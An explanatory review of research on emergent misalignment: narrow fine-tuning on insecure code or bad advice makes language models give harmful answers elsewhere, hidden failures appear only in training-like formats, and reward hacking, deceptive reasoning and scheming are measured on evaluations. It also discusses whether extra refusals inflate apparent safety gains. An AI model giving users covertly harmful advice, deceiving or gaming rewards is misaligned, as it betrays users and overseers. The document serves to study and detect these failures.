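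## Does narrow training change a model's behaviour broadly, and does size matter?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained and tested the same kind of behaviour, such as admitting ignorance or resisting flattery, and varied the answer length or model size. Training can also change behaviour on subjects that never appear in the training data, so a small amount of good or bad data might make a model better or worse in general.

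### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards, the model gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. This effect, where training on one narrow kind of bad output leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, is called emergent misalignment.

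Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in response to the same requests, and the other had the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on ordinary questions, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the code would harm a user who didn't expect it.

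The size of the effect depends heavily on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, made it more misaligned than training it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

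Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights, was enough to cause it. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, independently reproduced it in small open models using dangerous medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects and found misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

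### Is the effect stronger in larger models?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest comparison of sizes, with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For each open model, the table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure copy in two training runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

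| Open model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3 30B, base version | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | none | none |

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. That correlation depends mostly on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were less aligned after training on insecure code, which supports the result for large models.

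All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, which doesn't fit their suggestion that the effect needs a minimum model size. The effect was again stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. Any threshold therefore depends on the training data. Some of the test questions were about safety and harm, so bad medical advice was closer to the test than insecure code was.

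Results from smaller models are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on medical data and found misalignment rates of about 42% at 32 billion parameters and 0–9% at 8 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model had a rate of 0% when trained on insecure code instead. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 4.5% for Olmo 3.1 32B after training on bad medical advice, so models of the same size can differ greatly. Dickson and colleagues compared models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, though this trend wasn't statistically significant.

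The amount of training may explain part of the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training and found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93–100% of the task by step 8 of 40, when the last version without significant misalignment was saved. In a run of fixed length, a model that learns the task faster spends more of the run training after it has learned it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from bad data more quickly.

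A fairer test of size would stop training every model at the same score on the coding task, then compare their misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o during training, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

Models that were better aligned before training on insecure code also lost more alignment, even after the researchers controlled for size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how starting alignment can affect a comparison of sizes. It trained Qwen3 models repeatedly on their own output and measured how much more often they complied with harmful requests. The increase grew steadily with size, reaching about 65 percentage points at 32 billion parameters, while the 0.6-billion-parameter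 model showed no increase at first. But the smaller models already complied more often at the start, so they had less room to get worse.

The trend is fairly consistent for models above 200 billion parameters but not for smaller ones. So a developer who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on flawed data and finds no broad harm can't assume the same data is safe for a much larger model.

### Asking in the training format

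Whether a test detects emergent misalignment also depends on how closely its questions resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good chat replies. They then asked the models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, both as ordinary questions and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Ordinary question | Python string |
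|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With good replies in the mixture, the ordinary test missed the problem, but it was still there. Subject matter can have the same effect as format. After training on a mixture of 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80% harmless examples, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

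Training on good replies after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the Python instruction was only 0.41%, though still about ten times its rate on ordinary questions. The control dataset of legitimate requests for insecure code was more harmful than it first seemed. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions that resembled those requests.

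The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. Across three datasets, the code versions caused less misalignment on open questions, with an average drop of 52.5%. This may be one reason bad medical advice has a stronger effect than insecure code in other studies.

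Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would bring out misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful replies, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates the link for a single prompt, because they averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best result. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would be affected.

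Earlier studies reported that training on a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length between the datasets. A researcher who trains a model on long bad answers and then on short good ones may therefore mistake the effects of a change in length for a change in alignment.

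### Can narrow training make a model better?

OpenAI tested the opposite direction in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. A language model turned these descriptions into realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, each with criteria for judging the reply. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. A good reply withdraws the claim and states only what the user can check.

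The researchers replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded replies that met the criteria. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the model trained on the mix scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

They then compared the models on 53 other evaluations, on subjects including deception, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task). The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

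The improvement depended on the reward, not only on the data. The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

### Training on health alone

The clearest test of transfer between subjects used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points.

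The gains were uneven. On impossible coding tasks, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, while the score for avoiding deception in the reasoning trace rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. The increase from 84.0% to 87.7% on an evaluation of general misalignment was not significant. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the training conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

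This is behaviour transfer, because the model improved on subjects it wasn't trained on. The behaviour transferred better than abstention did from trivia questions to biographies, possibly because the health conversations rewarded judgement in many situations instead of rewarding one fixed sentence. But the two studies differ in models, training and measures, so comparing them can't show that this is the cause.

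### How much of the gain comes from refusing?

The model with all 15 traits also refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points.

However, seven of these 20 evaluations test the traits the model was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain in the published figures is only 6.1 points. Gains on some of the tests most relevant to safety almost disappear. The difference is −0.3 points for deception in the reasoning trace, 0.2 for scheming and 1.1 for deception in tasks with images. Much of the improvement on these tests may therefore come from refusing more often. Refusing can be the right response to a request to deceive someone, but it isn't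 evidence that the model is more honest when it does answer.

The trained model could also have become better at recognising tests. To check this, the researchers used 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 evaluations was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups measure different behaviours, so the difference may not be due to recognising tests, but a developer should expect the smaller gain in real use.

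### Does the improvement survive harmful training?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, training that normally causes emergent misalignment. For comparison, they fine-tuned a version from before the reinforcement learning in the same way. The table shows how far each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After trait training |
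|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the trait-trained model declined much less on other subjects. The beneficial traits may have protected it, or the protection may have come from its ordinary reinforcement learning, which the comparison model also lacked and which might make behaviour harder to change regardless of what it rewards. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to the compute-matched baseline would separate the two explanations.

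The researchers did compare the trained model with that baseline on harmful prompts. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline and from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the trained model. Both improved by similar amounts when the prompt asked for careful advice, so a general failure to respond to prompts doesn't explain the trained model's smaller drop.

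The study doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with scale. OpenAI was testing its own method, and many of the evaluations are internal. The training used realistic conversations, so rewarding honesty on short questions might not have the same effect. No one seems to have independently replicated the results on open models yet, although the method needs only written traits, generated conversations and a grading model. Repeating the study on several sizes of one open model family, with a second group trained on short questions about the same traits, would address most of these gaps.

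### Does training select a character?

The persona account is one explanation for both harmful and beneficial generalisation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. On this account, later training selects and adjusts one of them, which then shapes the model's behaviour across tasks. A malicious assistant would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, so training a model to do this makes malicious behaviour more likely elsewhere. In the same way, rewarding honest health advice would favour a more honest character.

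This fits the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant could have written the same answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which found directions in the model's activations that correspond to toxic characters. Steering the model along these directions made misaligned behaviour more common on many tasks.

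*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests that training might find a general change instead of a narrow one because the general solution has a lower loss on the training data and is less sensitive to small changes. A model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but this takes an extra term in the training loss.

Li and colleagues argue against the persona account. If fine-tuning switched the model to an evil character, misalignment shouldn't depend so much on how close a question is to the training data. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models prompted to act evil. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the prompt. But the correlation with the prompt ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to 0.69 for Gemma, so the evil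 prompt isn't a very clear standard for comparison.

A second result from Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea of one shared character. In an Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the direction associated with misalignment cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. But removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%. The two kinds of training evidently changed the model in different ways.

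Dubiński and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the account, in which a model learns different characters for different contexts. That would explain why a request for a Python string can produce harmful answers when ordinary questions don't. However, this version is much less useful for predicting behaviour, because researchers would have to know which contexts bring out which character.

### What can one short test predict?

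If a single character determined a model's behaviour on every task, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should also do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. That is more than they would expect by chance, but if scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model that beats another on one evaluation has only about a 54% chance of beating it on a second. After they removed the effect of general capability, the average correlation fell to 0.063.

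Using more tests helps, but only up to a point. If all pairs of tests have the same correlation $r$, the average score on $k$ tests has a correlation with one further test of

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

With $r = 0.107$, this correlation is 0.20 for five tests and 0.29 for 32. Jagadeesh and colleagues found nearly the same value, 0.288, when they used the main pattern in 32 evaluations to predict one they had left out. Even with unlimited tests, the correlation could not exceed $\sqrt{0.107} \approx 0.33$.

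Other studies find stronger links. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and found an average correlation of 0.540, with one factor explaining 60.2% of the variation. That factor correlated with general capability at 0.72, so part of the pattern may arise only because more capable models do better on these tests. OpenAI's models may also differ less from each other in general character than models from many developers do. The choice of models can change such results considerably. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 when 19 models were added to the first 21.

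A short factual test seems especially unsuitable for predicting refusals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate factors. The factor that included TruthfulQA, a short factual test, had a correlation of only 0.01 with how strictly models refused. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that even benchmarks for the same safety concept ranked models inconsistently, unlike benchmarks for the same capability.

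These weak correlations don't contradict the broad effects of training. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every test, and a part specific to that test. Across models, the general part has a standard deviation of 1 and the specific part a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between any two tests is then

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

If training raises the general part by 2, scores on every test rise by 2, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The training improves behaviour broadly, but knowing how two different models compare on one test is still almost no help in predicting how they compare on another.

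A single short test is therefore more useful for comparing a model before and after training than for comparing different models. Even then, the test has to be very different from the training data. If a model trained on short trivia questions abstains more often on new trivia questions, the task-specific part of the change could be the whole explanation. A broad change is more likely if the model also stops exploiting flaws in coding tasks, though the size of the change on other tasks is still uncertain. In the health-only experiment, for example, gains on four evaluations outside health ranged from 3.7 to 26.4 points.

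To look for hidden harm, a developer needs a test that resembles the training data. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, so it would have passed a short test of such questions. Asking the same questions in the format of each training dataset would have exposed the problem and taken little extra effort.
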